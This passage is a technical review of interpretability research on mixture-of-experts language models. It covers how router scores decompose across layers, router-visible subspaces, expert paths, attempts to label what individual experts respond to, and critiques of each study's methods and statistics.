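In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the decomposition to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. They ran the models on the first 32 tokens of up to 5,000 web texts. They split the scores by layer, then split each layer's contribution by attention head and expert, which they call a recursive split. Their main results exclude the first token of each text because its scores follow a different pattern.

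They measure a component's influence by the variance of the scores it gives to the experts in a layer. A component that gives every expert the same score has zero variance and cannot affect which experts are selected.

By this measure, the embedding has a strong influence in the first two mixture-of-experts layers, but this falls rapidly afterwards. Attention outputs matter most near the bottom of the model. From about the fifth layer of OLMoE onwards, the outputs of earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually have more influence than those of attention layers. The other models differ in detail, but mixture-of-experts outputs generally dominate in them too. Individual attention heads can still be important, as Li, Wang and colleagues found when they suppressed one in Qwen 1.5-MoE. Using integrated gradients, they also linked an average of 28% of the attribution for expert activations to specific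 heads. However, their example runs from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, and information cannot flow from a later layer to an earlier one within a single pass.

A few experts account for much of the long-range influence on routing. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 (counting layers from 0) affect routing most strongly around layer 6 and again near layer 10. The influence of expert 30 in layer 2 keeps growing until the last layer. In Qwen3, one expert in layer 2 has the most influence on nearly all later layers, while another in layer 1 mainly affects the layer directly after it. Some of these experts have extremely large outputs, but large outputs don't guarantee strong influence on routing. An expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite that other researchers singled out for its extreme outputs ranks only 55th in its layer for influence on the next router.

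Variance is a reasonable way to screen many components, but it does not measure contributions to the margin. If a component lowers the score of the last-ranked of 64 experts by 10 and leaves the others unchanged, its variance is about 1.5, but the selection stays the same. A component with a low variance can still determine which of two experts with close scores is selected.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also interpret positive scores as promoting experts and negative scores as inhibiting them, so they report that attention layers mostly inhibit experts, and do so more in later layers. But adding the same number to every score changes neither the selection nor the softmax weights, so the sign of a score means little by itself. In the worked example, the earlier expert gives A a negative score and still improves A's chances of being selected.

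### How the researchers checked the attributions

To test whether variance predicts changes in routing, the researchers set each layer 1 expert's score contributions in OLMoE to zero, one expert at a time. They measured how many places the original top eight experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 moved on average. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect. Across the layer 1 experts, the rank correlation between variance and this movement was 0.60 for layer 5, 0.71 for layer 10 and 0.58 for layer 15.

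The test supports variance as a rough guide, but it also counts changes in rank that don't affect which experts are selected. If the first and eighth experts swap places, the router still selects both. The test also subtracts terms from the recorded scores, so it does not show how the rest of the model would respond if the expert were missing.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the output of expert 9 in layer 1 with zeros, and the long-range influence of both layer 1 and layer 4 disappeared. Removing expert 14 in layer 4 had a similar effect, leaving only a faint trace of layer 1's influence. Removing a different influential expert from layer 1 left the influence of both layers in place. The researchers conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 and that the two must then act together to influence later layers.

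The experiment shows an effect missed by the decomposition, which counts only what each component writes directly to the stream. If expert 9 causes the router in layer 4 to select expert 14, the decomposition of a score in layer 10 attributes the result to expert 14. To find expert 9's indirect effect, the analyst must also decompose the layer 4 router's score for expert 14, or intervene as the researchers did.

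The pattern was much the same both on mathematical text and when the researchers changed the number of experts that OLMoE selects from 8 to 4, 16 or 64. They also swapped the eighth-ranked expert for the ninth, the tenth or the last, and found little effect on the variances in later layers. This is consistent with the margin argument, which concerns why the router selects an expert, not what the expert does afterwards. The swap result suggests that when two experts nearly tie for the last place, the choice between them often has little effect on later routing, so analysts may do better to study experts with larger gating weights.

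### Separating the routing signal from the rest of the stream

The decomposition by component shows where a score came from. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, instead divided the stream by direction, according to whether the router can respond to it. They write the router matrix as R = U Σ V^T, its singular value decomposition, in which the columns of V are perpendicular directions that span the rows of R. The stream h then splits into

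h_vis = V V^T h and h_blind = h − h_vis

Because R h_blind = 0, only the router-visible part, h_vis, can affect the scores. If the router rows are (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), the first two coordinates of the stream are visible and the third is not. The visible part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts, which means at most 64 of 2,048 dimensions in OLMoE and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues call the visible part the control signal and the remainder the content, and the selected experts process both.

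They tested the split on six models with 32 to 128 experts per layer, using about 2 million tokens of text. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the top-ranked expert from each part. The approximate accuracies were:

| Part of the stream | Top expert in the same layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind | 67% | 65–75% |

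The 99% accuracy is almost mathematically guaranteed, since the visible part determines the router's scores. The blind part cannot influence the current router, yet a probe can still predict the router's choice from it 67% of the time. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of what drives a routing decision.

Ye and colleagues infer from the last column that experts use the content to prepare the next layer's control signal. They also found that language, token identity and position are encoded mainly in the blind part, most clearly in the middle layers. But the blind part contains at least nine tenths of the dimensions, so probes have many more dimensions to use there. Probing a random subspace with as many dimensions as the visible part would be a fairer comparison, but they do not report one.

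The same caution applies to their finding that the control signal "rotates" between layers. The blind parts of neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.90, and the visible parts were much less similar. But each layer has its own router and so its own visible directions. If two OLMoE routers responded to unrelated directions, the visible parts of an unchanged stream would have a similarity of about 0.03 and the blind parts about 0.97. The result is good evidence that neighbouring routers respond to different directions, but it does not show that the model rewrites the information.

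This is compatible with a few experts in OLMoE and Qwen3 influencing many later routers, if routers share a few strong directions and differ in the rest. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that influence by partly shared routing directions. Ye and colleagues also found that router weights tend to be largest on the coordinates where the stream is largest. A probe using only the largest 2% of coordinates identified the top expert 31 to 78% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 1 to 6% for random coordinates.

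### Expert paths across layers

If each router responds to something different, the sequence of experts chosen across layers may describe a token more precisely than any single choice. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens, and grouped the tokens that had the same sequence of experts. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

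In Qwen3, they compared 500 paths of the colon token when it came before a type in Python code, before a list, and between hours and minutes. When plotted, the paths formed visibly different bundles, but the surrounding text also differs between these uses, so the plot alone does not show that the paths reflect the colon's function. In a similar example from Ternovtsii and Bilak's own small model, the experts selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" overlapped by 14% in the first two routing steps and 33% in the third. Gu and colleagues found paths that handle particular kinds of word under ordinary routing too, although the groups were less concentrated than in their model with shared routers.

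For a more systematic test, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, using the visible part, the blind part or the whole stream. They grouped tokens that stayed in the same clusters from layer 8 to layer 16, sampled 100 groups of each kind and discarded the roughly 5% that an automated rater found uninterpretable. Ten tokens from a group included on average 4.3 different ones for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole stream. Groups based on the blind part were thus coherent mainly because they repeated the same token, while those based on the visible part brought different words together.

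This supports the claim that the routing signal captures more than the identity of the word. It supports the claim in the paper's title less strongly, because the test used clusters instead of actual expert paths and did not score single experts on the same scale. The evidence that real paths are more coherent than single experts is mostly examples, which Ye and colleagues describe as typical of thousands of groups. A path also fixes nine choices instead of one, so its groups are much smaller, and small groups of similar tokens tend to look coherent however they are formed. A stronger test would compare paths with equally small groups of neighbours in the residual stream. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that paths, or the sets of experts selected together, may be easier to interpret than single experts, but they leave this for future work.

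### What attribution leaves unexplained

The contributions add up exactly to each score and to the margin between any two experts, but top-k selection can't be divided among them because it depends on the order of all the scores. Suppose the worked example had a third expert, C, with row (3, −4). Its score would be 3.8 − 1.4 − 0.7 = 1.7, far below those of A and B. Without the attention head, C would score 3.1, B 2.8 and A 2.6. The margin between A and B correctly shows that A needs the head, but it doesn't show that C, rather than B, would replace A. To find out what would happen without a component, an analyst therefore has to recompute the scores of all the experts.

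Backup paths complicate attribution as well as patching. Suppose an expert is selected by a margin of 1, and two heads each contribute 0.8 to that margin. Removing either head leaves the expert selected, but removing both does not. The selection alone does not determine how to divide credit between the heads. In models that use load-balancing biases, these also contribute to the margin.

Even a correct attribution may not explain a routing decision. If expert 9 in layer 1 raised a score, the analyst still needs to know what expert 9 responded to, and an expert or head may be polysemantic. Its output could reflect a punctuation mark in one sentence and a topic in another, with the same effect on the later router. Splitting the contribution by neuron or source token narrows the possibilities but produces many more terms. For an earlier expert, the analyst also has to explain its gating weight,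 which comes from another router and must itself be decomposed.

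## What the experts in large models respond to

Tracing a router score back to an earlier expert explains little unless the analyst also knows what that expert responds to. Most large models have few enough experts per layer that researchers can try to describe each one in words, but they disagree about how well this works. Some find experts that perform one narrow task, while others find that a typical expert handles many unrelated kinds of text.

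### Superposition in a toy mixture of experts

In theory, experts should be easier to interpret than dense layers. A dense layer runs every neuron on every token, so reserving a neuron for a rare feature would waste computation. Superposition avoids this waste by having features share neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer can instead keep neurons for rare features and run them only when the router selects their expert. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this idea in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* by adding experts to the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues.

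Each input x is a list of features. A feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Expert e compresses the list to m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = W_e x, x̂ = ReLU(W_e^T h + b_e)

The router selects k experts and adds up their reconstructions, weighted as usual. Training reduces the squared error of the result.

Column i of W_e is the direction in which the expert stores feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the expert stores the feature fully and 0 if the expert ignores it, so the squared lengths of all columns add up to roughly the number of stored features. Dividing by m gives the number of features per dimension. An expert that stores one feature as +1 and another as −1 on a single line has W_e = (1, −1), which gives 2 features per dimension. Any value above 1 indicates superposition. For a whole mixture, the measure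 is

features per dimension = (1/k) Σ_e p_e |W_e|²/m

where p_e reflects how much the router uses expert e.

The researchers gave every model 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model kept all 20 dimensions together, while the mixtures had 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 experts with 2, or 20 experts with 1, and ran 1, 2 and 5 experts at a time. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the number of experts rose. But the dense model also had the lowest reconstruction error at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. In this test, at least, the mixtures' lower superposition came with lower accuracy.

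The trend among the mixtures may be partly an artefact, because the paper describes p_e both as the probability that the router uses the expert and as the expert's average share of the gating weights. These are the same when one expert runs at a time. When k experts run, the probabilities add up to k but the shares add up to 1, so using shares makes the formula divide by k one time too many. That alone would halve the value for the 10-expert model and reduce the value for the 20-expert model to a fifth. The problem does not affect the comparison between the dense model and the 4-expert model.

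Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparser routing reduces superposition, but the three mixtures they compared differed in their number of experts and hardly in sparsity, since each ran 20 to 25% of its experts. A separate experiment varied sparsity by running one expert out of one, two or three. Individual experts again showed less superposition than the dense model, but the models in this experiment had only two or three features.

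They also use "monosemantic" to mean having less superposition, which is a weaker condition than one feature per neuron. For example, two features stored across two neurons as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) do not interfere with each other, but both neurons respond to both features.

Another experiment linked the features experts store to the inputs the router sends them. With ordinary random initialization, 387 of 1,000 experts stored exactly one feature without overlap. When an expert's feature was the only one present, the router chose that expert 67% of the time on average, compared with about 10% on all inputs. However, 461 experts stored no feature without overlap.

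### Single neurons inside trained experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* looked for the same effect in twelve trained language models, half of them with experts. The researchers used 58 concepts, such as nouns, loops in computer code, and fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific text. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. In every dense layer and every expert, they found the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two halves, then trained a simple classifier on 1 to 64 of them. If a single neuron is enough to recognise a concept, that neuron may be dedicated to it.

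For each concept, they reported the score from the best layer and, in models with experts, the best expert. Single neurons in experts often achieved nearly perfect F1 scores, while single neurons in dense layers scored clearly lower. The gap narrowed when the classifier could use more neurons. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Models with sparser routing also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128 experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which activates 2 of 8.

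The selection method favours models with many experts. The dense OLMo model has 32 layers to choose from, whereas OLMoE has 1,024 experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. The best of 1,024 noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of 32, even if the neurons are equally good. Mixtral has only 256 experts, so this bias also affects the trend with sparser routing.

The test data differ as well. For each expert, the researchers kept only the tokens that the router sent to it. An OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens on average, which would leave about 625 of the 5,000, with about 156 of those for testing. Filtering can also upset the balance between examples and non-examples. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are LaTeX fractions, a classifier that labels every token a fraction has an F1 of 0.95 without using any neurons. The researchers don't mention rebalancing the tokens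 after filtering. Without rebalancing, picking the best expert for each concept would favour experts with skewed samples. One could separate the neurons' contribution from the router's by subtracting the score of a classifier that uses no neurons and selecting from the same number of candidates in each model.

A neuron with a perfect score could still have more than one function. If it also responded strongly to something rare, such as chemical formulas, the non-examples would include hardly any of them, and the score would barely change.

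### Labels based on an expert's strongest outputs

The researchers next labelled whole experts. The router may select an expert whose output is close to zero, so they ranked passages by the size of what the expert adds to the residual stream:

g_i(x) |E_i(x)|

The researchers took the 40 passages with the highest values for each expert from about 2 million tokens of text. A language model read 20 of these, together with the three words that the expert's output favoured most at each peak, and wrote a one-sentence label. In a separate role, the same model received the label, 10 of the remaining passages and 10 passages from other experts in the layer, and judged which passages fitted the label. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

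Many labels describe a narrow operation instead of a subject. Expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and its label scored 1.0. To check such labels quantitatively, the researchers sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens. They measured how much the distribution of tokens each expert received differed from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They did the same for the tokens that the expert's output favoured.

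| Expert in OLMoE | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives almost the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer, but its output favours a much narrower set. An analyst who looked only at its input would miss its specialty. The names expert has the opposite pattern.

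The researchers take the higher output scores with 5,000 clusters as evidence that late experts perform precise tasks rather than cover broad domains. Some increase is expected for any expert, because dividing categories into smaller ones can never reduce this measure. The low scores with 10 clusters are better evidence that late experts do not cover broad domains, although coarse clusters such as "word stems" do not correspond to domains.

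A more serious limitation is that each label rests on a tiny and unusual sample. An average OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, or an eighth, but its label comes from the 20 passages where its output is largest. LaTeX brackets make up far less than an eighth of ordinary text. Unless the router uses expert 17 very rarely, most of the tokens that expert processes must be something else, and the label doesn't describe what it does with them.

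Some labels were too narrow even for the strongest outputs. Expert 10 in the same layer was labeled as responding to verbs of achievement and overcoming, because verbs like "defeat" and "prevail" stood out among its passages. Only one of the ten test passages matched the label. The others contained ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call" in the same grammatical position.

To test whether the labels relate to the model's predictions, the researchers picked 30 OLMoE experts and had a language model write 20 prompts for each from its label. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the expert being tested should run on the second "the" and favour "room". On most prompts, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and favours the word at all is in the top eight. The test therefore mainly shows that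 the labels predict when the router selects an expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left a given expert out 80% of the time. With 8 of 64 experts active, it would leave out a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time, so these prompts provide a baseline rather than separate evidence for the labels.

### The superposed specialization hypothesis

Lasy and colleagues based their account on which tokens the router selects an expert for, regardless of the size of the expert's output. Text contains far more fine-grained subjects and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. They hypothesize that the ones an expert handles are mostly unrelated, which they call superposed specialization. For instance, one expert responds both to herbs and spices and to a type of instruction in C code. Under the alternative, which they call domain specialization,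 an expert would handle related subjects, such as diseases, anatomy and surgery.

They give two reasons to expect this. The first, from superposition theory, is that unrelated features seldom occur together, so a model may do better by sending them to the same expert. This could be true even if experts have less superposition in their weights than dense layers, as in the toy study, because only the features that share an expert compete for its neurons. The second is load balancing. If a training batch deals mostly with one subject, a penalty on uneven use forces the router to spread that subject over all the experts. OLMoE's batches contained 4 million tokens, enough for many subjects, so the argument applies to that model only if the penalty acts on smaller parts of a batch.

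To test the hypothesis, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. A fully coherent expert's features would all fall in one cluster, while 20 random features would span about 16.6. An expert's features spanned an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. They are more closely related than a random selection, but they cover far more than one subject.

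The figure of 16.6 assumes that all clusters are the same size. If a few are much larger than the rest, random features would occupy fewer clusters, and the experts would be closer to random than the averages suggest. On the other hand, a coherent expert could also occupy several clusters. An expert devoted to LaTeX, for example, could draw on features for brackets, subscripts and Greek letters, which might belong to three different clusters. Counting the clusters occupied by 20 features from one known subject would show how many to expect from a coherent expert.

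Other results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not rule out the alternative. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier predicted the selected experts with an F1 of 0.79 when given 128 active features per token, but only 0.28 when given just the strongest feature. Routing therefore depends on many features, but these could still belong to one subject. The researchers also ran about 10 million tokens from 16 kinds of source, such as scientific papers, legal texts and code, through the same model. Most experts received tokens from each source at close to the average rate, although a few received code or scientific papers at a much higher rate. This is evidence against experts for entire types of document, but an expert for a grammatical construction could also receive tokens from each source at close to the average rate.

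### How RouterInterp describes an expert

Lasy and colleagues' labelling method, RouterInterp, has three steps. The first is to choose 45 features for each expert. A feature's rank depends on its estimated contribution to the expert's margin:

S = average of c⁺ when the router selects the expert − average of c⁺ when it does not

where c⁺ is the feature's contribution, with negative values set to zero. Subtracting the second average penalises features that favour the expert all the time, whether or not the router selects it. Each feature can belong to only one expert.

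The second step is to collect passages where the feature is active, for each feature. The router selects the expert in half of these passages and other experts in the rest. In the third step, a language model compares the two sets for each feature to find which part of the context matters, and writes a description of when the router selects the expert. For example, a feature for opening brackets might be active in all kinds of text, while the expert runs only on brackets that follow a function name.

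The resulting descriptions are often lists of unrelated conditions. For expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the list includes words for injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

Another language model tests each description by reading 100 passages and picking out those that match it. The router sent tokens from 15 of these passages to the expert, and none from the other 85. The table gives the average F1 for three sources of information about the expert.

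| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens that most often reach the expert | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Passages with the expert's strongest outputs | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Passages grouped by feature (RouterInterp) | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The middle row uses the labelling method of *The Expert Strikes Back*. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26. RouterInterp is clearly the best of the three, but its descriptions are still unreliable. On gpt-oss-20b, they had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, so more than half of the passages that seemed to match a description did not involve the expert. The language model's judgments seem reasonable, since it agreed with human raters on 86% of a small sample and the raters agreed with each other on 81%.

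Grouping passages by feature accounts for part of the gain. When a language model read ordinary, ungrouped passages that the router had sent to the expert, its descriptions scored 0.417 on gpt-oss-20b. The length of the descriptions matters too. As the number of features increased, the descriptions got longer and scores rose, though slowly after 25 features. A long list of conditions can predict an expert's selection better than a short label but is harder for a person to use.

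The negative passages may also make the task easier than it looks. An expert that receives an eighth of all tokens would receive none of 32 independent tokens only 1.4% of the time. Passages of that length without the expert are therefore likely to be unusual, perhaps because they are all about one subject. The language model could recognise that subject without understanding what the expert responds to.

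### Routing and the geometry of hidden states

The argument in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* starts from the router's equation. If P is the router matrix, the scores for two hidden states h and h' satisfy

|Ph − Ph'| ≤ |P| · |h − h'|

where |P| is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar hidden states must therefore have similar scores. The researchers prove a more detailed version that separates the directions along which the hidden states vary most from the rest. They conclude that specialization comes from how the model arranges its hidden states and that the router adds nothing of its own.

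The inequality does not support the abstract's claim that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use. In a router with the rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), the tokens (1, 0.2) and (2, 0.2) have different hidden states and scores of (3.2, 2.8) and (6.2, 5.8), but the router gives the first expert the higher score for both. Similar hidden states are therefore not necessary, and the researchers' own measurements on five models confirm this, since many pairs of distant hidden states had similar scores. Similar scores also don't guarantee the same selection when experts are nearly tied. The tokens (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) are almost the same and have similar scores, (3.05, 2.95) and (2.95, 3.05), but a router that selects one expert sends them to different ones.

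Small differences affect the lower-ranked experts. Keeping only the 1,200 main directions of the 2,048-dimensional hidden states rarely changed the top expert, but it changed the sixth-ranked expert for more than 40% of tokens.

The paper's second result concerns load balancing. Suppose that every hidden state is the sum of a shared part μ and an individual part that averages to zero over all tokens. When the scores are small, the softmax value of expert e is approximately

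1/N + (s_e − s̄)/N

where N is the number of experts, s_e is the expert's score and s̄ is the average score. Averaged over all tokens, the individual parts disappear and only the scores for μ remain. The penalty, here the squared distance from equal use, is then smallest when μ gives every expert the same score. In the example, the shared part (1, 0) adds 3 to both scores and so has no effect on the selection. If the second row were (2, −1), the shared part would give the first expert an advantage of 1 on every token, and the penalty would push the router to remove it.

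Measurements on gpt-oss-20b fit this account. The hidden states in a text become more alike in later layers, but the router's scores do not, because the router largely suppresses the direction that the tokens share. The router in Trinity-Mini, a model trained without the penalty, did not suppress this direction. But Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different algorithm, and its hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty.

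The result could explain why load balancing sometimes removes specialization by subject. If all the text in a small batch is about medicine, the tokens share the medical part of their hidden states, and the penalty trains the router to ignore that part. Lasy and colleagues make a similar argument from load balancing, but they predict that experts become mixtures of subjects, while the equations here imply only that the router stops responding to whatever its batches have in common.

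### The 60% overlap

To show that expert use is hard to interpret, the researchers took solutions written by 60 language models to 30 problems from a mathematics competition and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the tokens, then measured the overlap between sets by Jaccard similarity. Solutions to the same problem written by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems written by the same model. Solutions to the same problem written by the same model overlapped considerably more.

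The 60% overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance. If a model used its experts equally, each set would contain 80% of them. For two random sets of that size, about 64% of all experts would be in both sets and 96% in at least one, which gives an average overlap of about 67%. If half of the experts handled 80% of the tokens, the overlap expected by chance would be about 33%. So 60% could be below chance or far above it, depending on how evenly the model uses its experts.

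The comparison also shows that content matters, since changing the problem reduces the overlap even when the author stays the same. Changing the author reduces it about as much. This is not very surprising, because the language models that wrote the solutions differ in vocabulary, notation and how much they write, and the set of experts for an entire solution reflects all of these.

The paper's other findings challenge expert labelling more directly. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model was reading them. The experts it used diverged from those for the passage once it began to answer the question. In another test, the researchers removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers. The model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but its loss on answers rose substantially.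 The effect was weaker without the model's usual chat format, and a non-reasoning model did not show a comparable collapse. Both labelling studies used existing text, so their labels may miss what an expert does while the model writes its own, at least in models like gpt-oss-20b.

### How far the findings conflict

*The Expert Strikes Back* reports an F1 above 0.8 for most experts, while Lasy and colleagues obtained 0.305 with the same labelling method on OLMoE. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because F1 depends on the share of test passages that belong to the expert. Suppose a label fits 80% of an expert's passages and 20% of the others. With 10 passages of each kind, its F1 is 0.80. With 15 of the expert's passages and 85 others, the same label gets 0.55. The rest of the difference must have other causes. Lasy and colleagues also drew their positive passages from all those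 that the router sent to the expert, not just those that produced its strongest outputs, and their scoring model applied a stricter standard. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

The studies also differ in what they describe, since the claim about narrow tasks is mainly about what an expert writes when its output is large, while superposed specialization is about the inputs for which the router selects it. Both descriptions can be correct for the same expert. For example, an expert that closed brackets in code, mathematics and legal citations would perform one task on inputs from several clusters.

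To refute superposed specialization, researchers would have to show that a short label fits tokens sampled at random from everything an expert receives. To refute the claim about tasks, they would need evidence that an expert does different things with its unrelated features. They could average the expert's output over the tokens on which each feature is active and check whether the averages favour the same words. Both studies include OLMoE's last layer, so researchers could apply both tests to its expert 17.

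The geometric argument is compatible with both claims, since it would hold equally well if the model sorted its hidden states neatly by subject or by task. To refute the labelling studies, its proponents would need evidence about individual experts, for example that labels written from existing text fail on text the model generates. A successful label would not refute the geometric argument either, because it would only describe in words which hidden states a router row favours.

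The toy study is the hardest to compare with the others because it measures how many features an expert's weights store. This is possible only because the researchers created the features themselves, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model.

### What a routing label leaves out

Even a label that predicted every selection correctly would describe only when an expert runs. The description of expert 2 in gpt-oss-20b mentions injuries and electronic components but not what the expert adds to the residual stream in either case. The expert could process the two through largely separate neurons. As the two-neuron example showed, a nonlinear expert can apply very different matrices to two tokens with the same gating weight. Mankash and colleagues' experiment with private output coordinates also showed that the router's choice does not determine how cleanly the outputs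 stay separate.

Labels based on outputs come closer to the computation, but they require reading the expert's output through the model's final matrix. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes this method as unreliable in early layers, where an expert's output serves mostly as input to later layers. If an early expert marks a word as the subject of a sentence and a later attention head uses the mark to choose the verb, the words the expert directly favours may have nothing to do with grammar.

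Removing the expert would test the label more directly. If expert 17 closes LaTeX brackets, its removal should make closing brackets less likely in LaTeX and barely affect the many other tokens it receives. A large effect on those tokens would mean that the label describes only the expert's most conspicuous task. The researchers recommend this check, but their own test measured only each expert's direct contribution to the expected word.

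## Joining the circuits of all layers

A single layer's circuit shows what that layer adds to the residual stream, but the prediction also depends on what later layers do with the addition. Schug notes that the layers of a model with linear experts can be joined exactly. If the gating weights, attention patterns and normalization statistics are frozen at their values for one input, the whole forward pass is a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) followed by the softmax. He suggests this as future work and does not compute the map for a trained model. Golden computed similar maps for dense models, but he also had to freeze the activation functions.

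### Multiplying the layers

Take one token and two feedforward layers, without attention. Let e be the token's embedding, I the identity matrix, and M_1 and M_2 the effective circuits of the two layers, each including its frozen normalization factor. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so

x_1 = (I + M_1) e

x_2 = (I + M_2)(I + M_1) e = (I + M_1 + M_2 + M_2 M_1) e

Each of the four terms is a path from the embedding to the output. Suppose e = (2, 1) and M_1 is the earlier circuit [[0.2, 0.2], [0.5, 0]]. The second layer has one active neuron, which reads the second coordinate and writes to the first with a gating weight of 0.5, so M_2 = [[0, 0.5], [0, 0]].

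| Path | Matrix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | I | (2, 1) |
| Layer 1 only | M_1 | (0.6, 1.0) |
| Layer 2 only | M_2 | (0.5, 0) |
| Layer 1, then layer 2 | M_2 M_1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Total | | (3.6, 2.0) |

Multiplying the total by the model's final matrix gives the logits, so each path also contributes separately to each logit. Any biases add a constant.

The last path splits further into pairs of neurons. If neuron i runs in layer 1 and neuron j in layer 2, their share of M_2 M_1 is

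g_j g_i (w_in,j · w_out,i) w_out,j w_in,i^T

apart from the normalization factors. The dot product in brackets measures how far neuron j reads from the direction in which neuron i writes. It is the same for every token, so an analyst can compute it from the weights in advance. With 128 active neurons in each layer, there are 16,384 such pairs.

Attention adds paths between tokens. To include it, stack the vectors of all tokens into one long vector and let H_l be the frozen attention layer of block l. M_l then applies each token's own circuit to that token's part of the vector. Two blocks give

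(I + M_2)(I + H_2)(I + M_1)(I + H_1)

which expands into 16 terms. In "The turtle was", for instance, the term H_2 M_1 includes whatever the first feedforward layer wrote at "turtle" and the second attention layer then moved to "was".

Each further block multiplies the number of terms by four, so 24 blocks have about 2.8 × 10^14 terms. Splitting the layers into heads and neurons produces many more. With four heads and 128 active neurons per layer, a block has 5 × 129 = 645 options, so four blocks have about 1.7 × 10^11 paths, not counting the different tokens that a path can pass through. There are too many paths to list, but matrix multiplication gives the combined contribution of all paths through a chosen neuron.

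### What the frozen map leaves out

The frozen map shows exactly which paths produced an output. In the example, half of what layer 2 adds comes from the embedding and half from layer 1. But contributions can cancel. Two paths that add 5 and −5 to a logit both look important, although together they don't change it.

Like a single layer's effective circuit, the map is valid only for the input that produced it. Suppose the gating weight of layer 2's neuron is 0.25 times the second coordinate of x_1, which gives the 0.5 in the example. If we remove layer 1, the frozen map predicts a first coordinate of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. But the removal also lowers the second coordinate from 2 to 1, so the gating weight falls to 0.25 and the actual result is 2.25. In a full model, removing a layer might also change which neurons the router selects and which tokens attention reads from.

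The same expansion can explain part of this difference, because the neuron's gating weight splits into paths, like router scores. Here half of the gating weight comes from layer 1. To explain a prediction, an analyst therefore needs both the paths that carried information to the output and the paths that set the gating weights and attention patterns. Changing the gating weights in two layers at once also changes M_2 M_1 in a way that neither change would alone, which may have contributed to the large effect Schug found when he patched all layers.

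### The feedforward layer changes what attention learns

A model's layers also train together, so the design of one can affect what another learns. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) studied this in single-block transformers trained on three tasks. The tasks were adding 7 to a three-digit number (one digit at a time, starting with the ones), adding two numbers modulo 113, and counting how often each token occurs in a list of ten.

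They compared a dense feedforward layer, a gated one (GLU), and a four-expert mixture of each kind with one expert active per token. All had about the same total number of parameters, so each expert was a quarter as wide as the corresponding dense layer. After training, they set the feedforward output to zero and measured how many output tokens the model still got right, averaged over five runs.

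| Feedforward layer | Adding 7 | Modular addition | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 11.9% | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| GLU | 9.7% | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Mixture of experts | 44.3% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Mixture of GLU experts | 41.7% | 2.6% | 10.5% |

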